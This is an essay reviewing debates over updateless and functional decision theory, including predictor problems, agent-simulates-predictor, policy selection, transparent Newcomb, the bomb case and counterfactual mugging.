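The agent should cooperate with this opponent, and with any opponent who matches its choice more than 75% of the time, even though defecting is always worth 1 more than cooperating when the opponent's behaviour is held fixed. A search for copies of the agent would not find this opponent.

### Putting the algorithm in a graph

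Causal decision theorists draw a diagram with a node for the agent's act, and evaluate an option by setting that node. The obvious way to adapt this for UDT is to add a node for the output of the agent's algorithm. In a prisoner's dilemma between identical agents, arrows run from the algorithm's node to both players' actions. Setting the node to "cooperate" makes both players cooperate and get 2 each, while setting it to "defect" makes both defect and get 1 each. For the opponent who matches 80% of the time, the diagram also needs a node for the chance element.

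Soares and Fallenstein accept that this would work if somebody supplied the diagram, but nobody knows how to draw one from a detailed description of the world. A description in terms of molecules doesn't label anything as an algorithm. Causal decision theory has a milder version of the same problem, since an act is also the result of many transistors or neurons rather than a single thing. UDT must also distinguish algorithms from the physical processes that run them, and recognise when two processes run the same algorithm, even if somebody wrote the second program in a foreign language or deliberately scrambled it.

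Soares and Fallenstein add that finding every copy wouldn't be enough. Someone would still have to specify how changing one algorithm's node affects the nodes of other algorithms, including algorithms that merely correlate with the agent's and algorithms that use a rough model of it.

There also may not always be a fact about which algorithm a physical process runs. Consider a circuit whose output voltage is high only when both of its input voltages are high. It calculates "and" if high means "true", but it calculates "or" if low means "true", because its output is low whenever at least one input is low. The physics is the same under both interpretations. If UDT's advice depends on whether a predictor runs the agent's algorithm, it might therefore depend on how somebody interprets the predictor's circuits.

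This ambiguity is fairly harmless. Suppose a predictor outputs a high voltage when the agent takes one box, and a high voltage causes a machine to put the money in. We can call that output "one" or "both", because either way the money goes in when the agent takes one box, and *D* can include whatever translation is needed between the agent's output and the voltage.

But if we allow any translation, almost anything can count as an instance. Somebody could invent a reading of a passing cloud that gives the agent's decision. The restriction that ruled out the piece of paper should also rule out the cloud, since nobody could construct the reading without already knowing the decision. A psychologist's hunch is a harder case, because it may track the agent's decision very closely without following the same steps, and we couldn't tell from circuit diagrams or brain scans whether to remove it.

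Soares and Fallenstein also ask what it would mean for the program that always returns Low to choose High, and whether a rock with "Low" written on it is an agent. With the piece of paper, the worry was that the agent might mistake an inscription for itself. With the rock, the problem is that it isn't deciding anything, so it's unclear why we should be able to fill its gap with another word.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz asks why Yudkowsky and Soares don't use the supposition "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in the present decision problem". This is a good way to avoid supposing that an algorithm returns something it doesn't, and it involves no contradiction because some possible agents do choose A. It resembles Leong's comparison between different hitchhikers. However, it doesn't make it easier to find every place where the agent's decision matters. Agents who take both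 boxes may differ from one-boxers in many ways, and somebody still has to decide which differences to carry over, such as what the predictor forecast, and which to ignore, such as what a printed slip says.

### An agent that can predict its predictor

A predictor can prove what the agent will do by reasoning about the agent's code, without running the agent or anything like it. This leads to a problem called "agent simulates predictor", which the computer scientist Gary Drescher proposed. In this problem, the agent has enough computing power to work out the predictor's forecast, and ends up poorer as a result.

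*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* gives a formal version. It uses Peano arithmetic and a stronger set of axioms called ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. ZFC can prove that everything Peano arithmetic proves is true, but Peano arithmetic can't do the same for ZFC. The predictor searches for proofs in ZFC up to a certain length, and fills the opaque box only if it proves that the agent will take one box. The agent searches through all proofs in Peano arithmetic. It looks first for a proof that some action pays $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000 and then $0, and it takes the first action for which it finds one. What happens is this:

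1. The predictor's search has a limited length, so the agent can follow it to the end and prove whether the box is full.
2. If the box is full, the agent can prove that taking both boxes pays $1,001,000, so it takes both.
3. If the box is empty, the agent can't prove that any action pays more than $1,000. It can prove that taking both pays $1,000, so again it takes both.
4. This argument is short, and the predictor can prove it in ZFC.
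5. The predictor leaves the box empty and the agent gets $1,000.

A program that did nothing except return "one" would have got $1,000,000.

In terms of the removal procedure, the agent has filled in one of its own gaps. After working out that the forecast is "both", it treats the forecast as a constant and removes itself only from the action. It can even meet Nesov's stricter condition, because it proves what the forecast is without first knowing its own decision. But it can't prove that the forecast matches its decision, because it doesn't know that the predictor's axioms are reliable.

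If the two sides swap their axioms, the predictor searches through all proofs in Peano arithmetic, and the agent searches through proofs in ZFC up to a large but limited length. The agent can then prove that the predictor's reasoning is reliable, and therefore that the box is full if and only if the agent takes one box. It can't prove that any action pays $1,001,000, but it can prove that taking one box pays $1,000,000, so it takes one box and gets the million.

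A commenter on the post suggests that one could defend the losing agent on the grounds that it has no reason to trust the predictor, but still finds the result worrying. The agent's axioms prove that taking one box pays $0 but don't prove that it pays $1,000,000. It would be less strange if they proved both or neither.

Dai had noticed a similar failure in a prisoner's dilemma where one player can simulate the other. If the "mathematical intuition" in his theory is designed to be as accurate as possible, it runs the full simulation, which removes the link between the two players' decisions. He thought the player might do better with a less accurate intuition, but UDT gives the player no way to choose one. He added the case to his list of unsolved problems.

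The same weakness shows up in bargaining. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game in which a human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, both get nothing. The human knows that the agent is a powerful predictor, so he writes 9. The agent predicts this and writes 1, the best reply to 9. The human wins $9 because he couldn't simulate the agent.

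### Choosing before the forecast is known

A natural fix is for the agent to choose its policy before it has worked out the forecast. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (abramdemski, 2017) does this with a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it runs. The agent runs the inductor briefly and uses the rough probabilities to choose a policy for how to use the much better probabilities from a longer run.

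In the "agent simulates predictor" problem, the predictor has less computing time than the agent, but more than the agent spends choosing its policy. The predictor can therefore work out which policy the agent chooses and base its prediction on it. The agent doesn't know the prediction when it chooses, but expects it to match the policy, so it chooses a policy of taking one box.

If the predictor fills the box for anyone who takes one box at least 95% of the time, the agent can take both boxes slightly less than 5% of the time and earn nearly 0.05 × $1,000 = $50 more on average.

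abramdemski applies the same idea to an agent whose creator wants it to plant flowers. Planting is costly for the agent, though less costly than never existing. The creator reads the code carefully and runs the agent only if it will predictably plant them. An agent that chooses its policy after working out that it exists has no reason to bother with the flowers, like a hitchhiker who starts thinking about the fare once she is safely in town. If it chooses earlier, it plants them.

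Each example has a right moment for the agent to choose its policy, but there is no general rule for finding it. If the agent chooses too early, its probabilities are nonsense and so is its policy, and if it waits too long, it already knows the forecast. abramdemski calls the method "just a dirty trick which doesn't provide any insight", but defends it as a trick that solves more problems than other known tricks.

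In *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem*, Leong questions whether a decision theory should have to solve agent simulates predictor. Yudkowsky and Soares defend Newcomb's problem as fair because the payoff depends on what the agent decides, not how it decides. Leong points out that this defence doesn't seem to cover a predictor that can forecast only fairly simple algorithms. If one agent takes one box by reflex and another does so after a huge calculation, the predictor may recognise only the first as a one-boxer.

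One commenter suggested imagining a long series of such games in which the predictor learns from earlier rounds. The predictor would eventually forecast any agent that sticks to a policy, whatever the agent's code, so only the policy would matter. Another commenter thought the problem was worth solving anyway because it captures something about real bargaining.

Some of these problems, fair or not, need a gap that the removal procedure doesn't provide. Suppose a predictor runs the agent for at most *N* steps and assumes it will take both boxes if it hasn't finished by then. If the agent takes *t* steps, *D*("one", *t*) is $1,000,000 when *t* is no more than *N* and $0 otherwise, while *D*("both", *t*) is $1,000 either way. The agent has to choose how long to think as well as what to return. A description with gaps only for the answer would not distinguish a slow one-boxer from a fast one.

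### Should the problem mark the gaps?

All these difficulties disappear if the problem statement marks every place where the agent's decision enters. Some contributors to Less Wrong thought that a well-posed problem ought to do this, with a world program that takes the agent's strategy as an input and contains no other reference to the agent's choices. A decision theory then takes the world program and returns a strategy. This is roughly how textbooks present decision problems. It also makes incomplete problems easier to notice and excludes silly ones, such as a world that pays a dollar if and only if the agent's source code, read as a number, is prime.

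Those who preferred a world program without inputs answered that people live inside the world they are trying to affect. They also did not worry about the prime number problem, because the payoff there is the same whatever the agent does. The agent can work that out and then choose any action.

Their main argument was a challenge to explain how someone writing a decision problem could make sure that nothing in the world program depends on the agent except through the marked input. The program might contain a planet, a few billion people, and a scrambled copy of the agent's code, with everything in it renamed, running on a simulated computer inside several other simulated computers.

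The other side replied that the world program is written before the strategy exists, so its author can't copy the strategy into it. On this view, if the world contains a copying machine, the program should describe the machine. But an author can copy the agent's code without knowing what the agent will decide, and nobody gets to choose how the real world's program was written.

A critic of UDT1 raised the same issue. He noticed that a program for the transparent version of Newcomb's problem can use the agent's algorithm `S` for both the agent and the predictor's copy, or use a separate constant for the copy. The two programs give the same result for whatever the agent actually does, but the one with the constant favours taking both boxes. He worried that whoever writes `S` twice has already answered the question that UDT was supposed to settle.

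Dai replied that `S` is a fixed piece of code, not a variable, and that the agent is meant to find where the world calls it. Someone else suggested that if two translations of a problem disagree, the problem must be incomplete. The critic rejected this, arguing that the physical facts were complete and that the only thing missing was what would have happened had the agent decided differently, which a decision theory is supposed to provide.

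The critic seems right about this. In the table for `world2()`, a single world with nothing left out gives four different scores for taking both boxes. Marking the gaps in advance doesn't help an agent that has to act in an unmarked world, though it is reasonable in a textbook, where the author knows what she means by a predictor.

Such an agent can search for proofs instead, and Soares and Fallenstein point out that it then never has to locate itself. But it does have to find the proofs, which may be very long or may not exist.

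Nesov's remark that anyone who could find all the instances would have "already solved the problem" therefore applies to his own procedure too. Once we have *D*, comparing the options is routine. Nesov wondered whether an agent could avoid the search by making itself incomprehensible to its own formal system, so that it couldn't derive anything silly from its own code. But he didn't see how to do this from the outside, for an agent one can't rewrite.

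In 2025 he wrote that some confusion about this was still appropriate, because there was no satisfactory general account of how one program's behaviour influences another's when neither program contains the other. One can say that the agent's program controls the predictor's, or that the predictor's program analyses the agent's, and he wanted a theory that covers both descriptions. He added that people affect the world partly through what others conclude about how they might behave, so an account that only looks for the agent's code inside the world leaves out something important.

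## Whether the best policy is still the right choice once you know where you are

Removing the agent gives each option a score without contradiction. Someone can accept those scores and still deny that the agent should act on them after seeing which situation it is in.

Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes is an example. The small box always holds $1,000. In the version in *Coherent Care* (Demski, 2026), the predictor fills the large box only if it predicts that the agent would leave the small box behind after seeing the large one full. As before, a full large box holds $1,000,000, the predictor is right 99% of the time, and an agent who finds the large box empty takes both.

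With the agent removed, four things can happen:

| Response to a full box | Predictor right (99%) | Predictor wrong (1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the large box only | Full: $1,000,000 | Empty: $1,000 |
| Take both | Empty: $1,000 | Full: $1,001,000 |

The rows average $990,010 and $11,000, so a UDT agent who sees the million leaves the small box.

An agent who updates can use the same table. She sees the million, so she crosses out the two cells where the large box is empty. The remaining cells give $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,001,000 for taking both, so she takes both. She has removed every instance of herself, including the prediction, and her calculation contains no contradiction. The removal procedure therefore doesn't determine whether to cross out cells, and UDT needs a separate rule against crossing them out.

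If the predictor is perfect, the right-hand column disappears, and crossing out the empty boxes leaves no score for taking both. This is a problem for the agent who updates, but it hardly gives her a reason to take one box, since even the smallest chance of error makes taking both look better again.

### The million in plain view

Schwarz argues for taking both boxes in *On Functional Decision Theory*. The argument is short:

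1. The million is in the large box, and the agent can see it.
2. Nothing she does now will take it out.
3. So she gets $1,001,000 if she takes both boxes and $1,000,000 if she takes one.
4. She wants as much money as possible, so she should take both.

Evidential decision theorists agree with causal theorists here, because taking one box is no longer evidence about money the agent can already see.

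Schwarz makes the same point about blackmail. A man has done something that would ruin him if it came out, and he can keep it quiet with a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is very good at predicting who will pay, but not infallible. Functional decision theory tells the man to refuse, because people who refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz calls this advice "insane", since the man is already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be. But Schwarz admits that this isn't much of an objection, because neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

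*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019) states the reasoning as a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs. If a decision-maker is certain what state the world is in and how much utility each act would produce, she should choose the act that produces the most. MacAskill thinks any plausible decision theory must satisfy this principle.

### Making a situation impossible

The best-known reply comes from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in an exchange with an anonymous correspondent that MIRI published as *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017). Soares holds that the whole point of running a decision theory is to make bad futures impossible, or at least very unlikely.

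He starts with a case where causal theorists already do this. An agent can take $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will hit her brain and make her do the opposite of what she normally would, and she would then need a $1,000 hospital visit. She also knows that she will take the $100 if and only if the ray hits her.

An evidential theorist takes the $1 because she reasons that taking the $100 would mean she had lost $900 overall, so she fits the problem's description of her. A causal theorist takes the $100 even when no ray has hit her. The description is therefore false of her, and she cannot be put into the problem as stated, which counts in her favor.

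Soares thinks an agent who takes only the large box in the transparent Newcomb problem deserves the same credit. A perfect predictor would leave that box empty only if she would take both boxes when it was full, so she never sees it empty.

The correspondent was uneasy about a related problem, in which a homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest, perfect predictor knows whether the rumour is true. It sends her a letter asking for $1,000 only if she has no termites and will pay, or has termites and won't pay.

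| Response to the letter | Termites | No termites |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 |
| Refuse | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing |

The correspondent argued that once she has the letter, she should pay, because if she pays, she must be free of termites. Soares answered that paying has no effect on termites. Her response only determines which houses get letters. If 10% of houses have termites, then on average people who pay lose $100,900 and people who refuse lose $100,000.

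Soares suggests that she should act as if she doesn't yet know whether her situation is contradictory. To decide whether to send the letter, the predictor has to imagine her reading it in a house without termites. If she would refuse, that scene is impossible, and the predictor won't send the letter to such a house. Soares writes that "forcing the contradiction never works, but it always would've worked": if she gets the letter and refuses, the house has termites, but if it had been free of them, her refusal would have kept the letter from being sent.

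Causal theorists also refuse to pay for the letter, so this example won't persuade them to leave $1,000 in a transparent box. They disagree with Soares about whether an outcome that the agent's observations rule out can count for or against her choice. Schwarz and Soares could both accept every number in the table, but Schwarz counts only the cells with a full box, since the agent can see that the box is full. Soares counts the other cells too, because an agent who would take both boxes seldom sees a full one.

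The correspondent described Schwarz's position as follows. Functional decision theory is best in advance, but someone who cares about her own life from now on should do whatever is best given what she has learned.

Soares's slogan is also literally true only if the predictor is perfect. At 99% accuracy, one in a hundred people who would take both boxes still sees the million-dollar box full and leaves with $1,001,000. This involves no contradiction, because her disposition to take both boxes only made the situation unlikely.

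### A bomb in the left box

MacAskill gives a much harsher example of an unlikely situation. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. The left box is free but contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death if she takes it. A predictor who died long ago put the bomb there because she expected the agent to take the right box. She would have left the bomb out if she had expected the agent to take the left box. Her predictions are wrong once in a trillion trillion cases. The agent is the last person in the universe, so nobody will ever predict the agent's choices again.

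Under functional decision theory, she should take the left box. MacAskill considers this worse than the strangest advice of causal or evidential decision theory, and it plainly violates Guaranteed Payoffs.

A commenter pointed out that UDT's recommendation depends on what the agent saw in the predictor's simulation. If the simulated agent saw an empty left box, the best policy is to take the left box when it is empty and the right box when the left one contains a bomb. UDT then recommends the right box when there is a bomb, as everyone else does. UDT recommends taking the left box with the bomb in it only if the predictor forecast how the agent would respond to seeing the bomb.

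On that reading, suppose burning to death is as bad for her as losing *L* dollars. A policy of taking the left box even with a bomb in it loses her *L* × 10⁻²⁴ dollars on average, while a policy of taking the right box loses her about $100. The first policy is better unless *L* is above 10²⁶. Someone who would give up any sum to avoid burning could therefore follow UDT and take the right box. But people who drive across town to save $100 accept a far higher risk of a horrible death than this, so most of us can't avoid the problem that way.

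Abram Demski defended taking the left box in the comments on MacAskill's post. The choice is optimal under the same probabilities that define the problem. Demski said that objecting to it because there turned out to be a bomb is like losing a bet with trillion-trillion-to-one odds in your favour and then complaining that it was a bad bet.

The comparison is imperfect because a gambler who has lost can't withdraw the bet, whereas the agent can still take the right box. But nobody would bet with a gambler known to withdraw every losing bet, and the predictor was checking whether the agent would back out in the same way.

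MacAskill also objected to judging choices by prior expected utility at all. Suppose I expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but after tasting both, I prefer hummus. Avocado has the higher expected utility by my prior, yet I should obviously choose hummus. Demski replied that a policy can depend on what I have tasted, and the best policy by my prior is to choose whichever sandwich I turn out to prefer. This answers the objection and shows that most updateless choices are ordinary.

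### Who ends up better off

Supporters of functional decision theory often argue that its followers get more of what they want. Schwarz answers that this depends on how we measure success. If two agents each see a full box, the one who takes both boxes leaves with $1,000 more. The one-boxer comes out ahead only if we also count how often each agent sees a full box.

Schwarz agrees that this second measure makes sense for an engineer building an agent to do well over its whole life. He allows that purely selfish agents in a world like ours might do better if they followed functional decision theory. But the engineer could instead change what the agent wants. A causal agent with enough pride would rather be ruined than give in to blackmail, and one that cares about its twin will cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. Such an agent would still take both transparent boxes, but Schwarz thinks this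 situation practically never arises.

*Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, a critique from June 2026, imagines a government that tortures anyone who believes in functional decision theory. A commenter replied that one can imagine a world that punishes the followers of any theory, and that functional decision theory wins on "fair" problems such as Parfit's hitchhiker. MacAskill had already objected that the appeal to fair problems is a weak argument until somebody defines them.

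In Schwarz's own counterexample, which involves no hostile government, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather exist miserably than not exist. His father faced the same choice and may have followed functional decision theory. Suppose a miserable life is worth 6, a childless life 10, and never having existed 0. Let *q* be the probability that the father decided by the same procedure as the son, and assume that if he didn't, he would have had the son regardless.

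- Having children: 6
- Not having children: 10 × (1 − *q*)

If *q* is above 0.4, then under functional decision theory, the man should have children and be miserable. Schwarz points out that causal theorists in the man's position live much better lives. This is true of those who exist, but a defender of functional decision theory would want to include the sons who were never born. That returns to the original disagreement about whether to count situations that the agent knows he isn't in.

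### Do acts and policies answer different questions?

Perhaps both sides are right. MacAskill distinguishes a criterion of rightness, which says what makes an act right, from a decision procedure, which is a method for choosing. A chess player wins by checkmate but plays better by following rules of thumb than by thinking only about checkmate. MacAskill proposes applying causal decision theory to everything separately, including acts, characters and rules. Defecting in a prisoner's dilemma may then be the right act, even though it is right to be the sort of person who cooperates.

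Cole Wyeth makes a similar distinction in *Action theory is not policy theory is not agent theory*. In a sequel, *What makes a theory of intelligence useful*, action theory is about choosing the best action, policy theory is about the best way to make decisions when the environment may read the agent's policy directly, and agent theory is about how best to build a physical agent with limited computing power. According to Demski, Daniel Herrmann also believes that UDT and its older rivals address different questions.

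The trouble is that the person looking at the full box still has to take the small one or leave it. *Coherent Care* argues that she should leave it, and that the two answers really do compete. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Causal and evidential theorists usually treat a decision problem as a set of beliefs and a set of available acts. Demski calls this a decision-point.
2. A decision-point doesn't show whether an agent could ever be in the problem. In the smoking lesion, for example, causal theorists smoke. If they know this about themselves, the statistics linking smoking to the lesion can't be true of people like them.
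3. A decision problem should therefore be a function that takes a decision procedure and returns a world and a utility. It may call the procedure at several decision-points, but can't read its source code.
4. We should blame a procedure for a bad result only if it had accurate beliefs about the problem. Demski calls such problems calibrated.
5. A calibrated problem may still include a predictor who asks what the agent would do on seeing something that never happens.
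6. The better procedure is the one with the higher average utility on the problem.
7. With transparent boxes, procedures that leave the small box have the higher average, so leaving it is the better decision.

The first three steps are fairly persuasive. Soares's cosmic ray is another example of the second step. Demski acknowledges that the philosopher David Lewis would have resisted the fourth, because Lewis wanted causal decision theory to advise people who are mistaken about themselves.

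Schwarz could stop at the sixth step. The average includes cases where the large box is empty, even though the agent can see that it's full. Someone could accept the average as a way to compare agent designs and still deny that the best design always does the right thing.

*Coherent Care* has a second argument that doesn't depend on averages. Something is an agent because its parts serve shared purposes, as a shark's skin helps it swim and a heart pumps blood. Advising someone to become a one-boxer, and then to take both boxes when she sees the million, sets her parts against each other, which good advice shouldn't do.

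This argument works only as far as the agent's purposes are shared. Demski accepts that an agent might care only about the world it is actually in, and that working out which world that is might be part of working out what it values. Such an agent could reasonably refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging, so the argument doesn't show that every agent should be updateless.

### Might she be the simulation?

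We could also replace the fifth step with a requirement that the agent have accurate beliefs even when she exists only in the predictor's imagination. When she sees a full box, she would then have to conclude that it *appears* full and that she may be a simulation.

This changes the advice even for a causal theorist who updates. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that she is the simulation, and she cares about how much money the real agent gets. If she is simulated, taking only the large box causes the predictor to put in $1,000,000, so the real agent gets $1,000,000 instead of $1,000, a gain of $999,000. If she is real, leaving the small box costs her $1,000. Her average gain from leaving it is therefore 0.5 × 999,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = $499,000.

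*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) examines how closely a causal decision theorist with beliefs of this kind can match UDT's choices. One of its methods treats each observation separately and holds the responses to all other observations fixed. The agent then accepts a response exactly when no slight shift towards another act would raise expected utility as calculated in advance. This brings causal decision theory much closer to UDT, but the agent can also accept a policy that isn't the best overall, because the method only tests slight shifts.

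It matters that the simulated agent cares about the real one. A commenter on MacAskill's post imagined a person at the bomb who cares only about herself, whichever copy she is. If she is simulated, her choice makes no difference to her, because she stops existing as soon as she makes it. If she is real, the left box kills her. So she takes the right box. UDT can't represent her values, because it assigns utility to whole histories of the world, without marking which person in them is "me". The commenter thought this was a real problem for people, who plausibly have such values, but less of a problem for an AI designed without them.

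### A commitment that nobody made

People who dislike the idea of influencing the past sometimes find UDT easier to accept as a general commitment. The agent resolves once, in advance, to do whatever she would have wanted to commit to. When she later leaves the small box, she is keeping that resolution.

Soares says that even a causal theorist should make this commitment for every problem that begins in her future, because it will cause predictors to treat her better. He thinks people can keep it, much as they keep New Year's resolutions.

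Problems that began in the past are harder. Soares mentions a variant of the virus blackmail from his paper with Fallenstein, in which the researcher already has the AI's original source code and the AI can still rewrite itself before he decides whether to release the virus. A causal AI doesn't see how rewriting itself now could alter a prediction based on its old code, so it pays $100 million, while an AI that follows functional decision theory refuses.

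Soares concedes that no argument would persuade a true causal decision theorist here. He appeals instead to people who haven't settled on a theory and find the payment absurd.

The commitment reading has the same gap when an agent has never thought about the matter. In the discussion of the bomb, one commenter observed that even a selfish person would have wanted to commit to the left box before opening her eyes. The second commenter replied that she could say she had made no such commitment, and admitted not knowing how to answer her. The first then agreed that the right box would be rational for her. Making a promise gives someone a reason to keep it, but it isn't obvious why she would have a reason to keep a promise she only would have made. Agents who honour such promises do better on average, but this doesn't help, because the average includes the situations whose relevance is in question.

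Refusing to pay doesn't have to involve breaking a plan either. A reader of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (Soto, 2024) mentioned sophisticated choice, in which an agent predicts what she will later want to do and plans around it. In counterfactual mugging, she expects to refuse and then does, so she is consistent. Dai answered that, given the chance before the coin toss, she would still turn herself into an agent that pays. This is strange for a theory of rational choice, but the reader thought that demanding that an agent never need commitments might beg the question.

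### How much to leave unknown

Advice to ignore what one has seen should make anyone suspicious. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) describes I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free evidence can't lower a rational agent's expected utility. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the state of the world is independent of what the agent does. Brian Skyrms showed in 1984 that the guarantee can fail without this assumption.

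An evidential theorist expects to do worse in Newcomb's problem if she can see inside the large box. When the box is opaque, she takes it alone and expects $990,000. When it is transparent, she takes both boxes whatever she sees, so before looking she expects $11,000, which is $979,000 less, even though looking is free.

Soto argues that the same can happen with mathematical facts. Suppose a predictor asks an agent for $100 if the trillionth digit of pi is even. If the digit is odd, the predictor gives the agent $1,000, but only if the agent would have paid had it been even. An agent that would pay and considers the two equally likely can expect to gain 0.5 × $1,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $450. An agent that calculates the digit first and acts on the answer never pays, so it never gets the $1,000.

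But knowing the digit may be useful for something else. Say a quiz show offers $2,000 for correctly saying whether the digit is odd or even:

| | Predictor | Quiz | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't calculate the digit | $450 | $1,000 | $1,450 |
| Calculates it and always uses it | $0 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Calculates it and uses it only in the quiz | $450 | $2,000 | $2,450 |

In his reply to Soto, Yudkowsky in effect recommends the bottom row. An updateless agent never has to stay ignorant, because it responds to new information the way its past self would have wanted.

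Soto agreed, and said the real difficulty is deciding which actions should depend on which information. That is easy in the table, because the agent knows about both games from the start. An agent that doesn't know what is coming has to choose a rule for using information while it still knows very little. If it waits and chooses the rule based on what it has learned, it has already updated.

Choosing early can go badly when other agents do the same. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other. Suppose that when only one driver swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gets 1. Both get 0 if both swerve, and both lose 10 if they crash. A driver who is 95% sure that the other will swerve values going straight at 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45, and swerving at −0.05. She might commit to going straight before she learns anything that could change her mind. If both drivers start with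 this belief and commit to going straight, they crash.

One reader proposed updating on calculations but not on observations. Such an agent would never have a reason to avoid thinking, and it would still leave the small transparent box. It would do badly if someone played Soto's game with digits of pi, but the reader doubted that such games are common and was willing to accept the loss. Soto objected that there is no sharp line between calculating and observing, and that other agents might not adopt the same rule. The proposal would also bring back the "agent simulates predictor" problem, in which the agent loses by working out the forecast.

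*Coherent Care* returns to the question in 2026 without settling it. Demski admits that UDT doesn't give a single procedure that is best for every problem, because somebody has to supply the agent's prior. Causal and evidential theories need only the agent's present beliefs. One of the main open questions for supporters of UDT is therefore what a real agent's prior is and which mathematical truths it should already contain.

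Nesov remarked that UDT makes an agent forget both too much and too little. It forgets too much because a maximally ignorant agent can't calculate a good policy, or perhaps even write one down. If the agent forgets less, it has to choose how much to forget. Nesov compares this to choosing an adviser, since each amount of forgetting produces a different, more ignorant agent whose policy the original agent will follow.

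UDT makes the agent forget too little, because the ignorant version keeps the original agent's preferences and basic picture of the world. Nesov would allow an adviser to forget even the laws of physics, so that it could coordinate versions of the agent that live under different laws. The original agent would have to decide whether to follow such an adviser before looking at the policy, based on what it knew about the adviser's nature.
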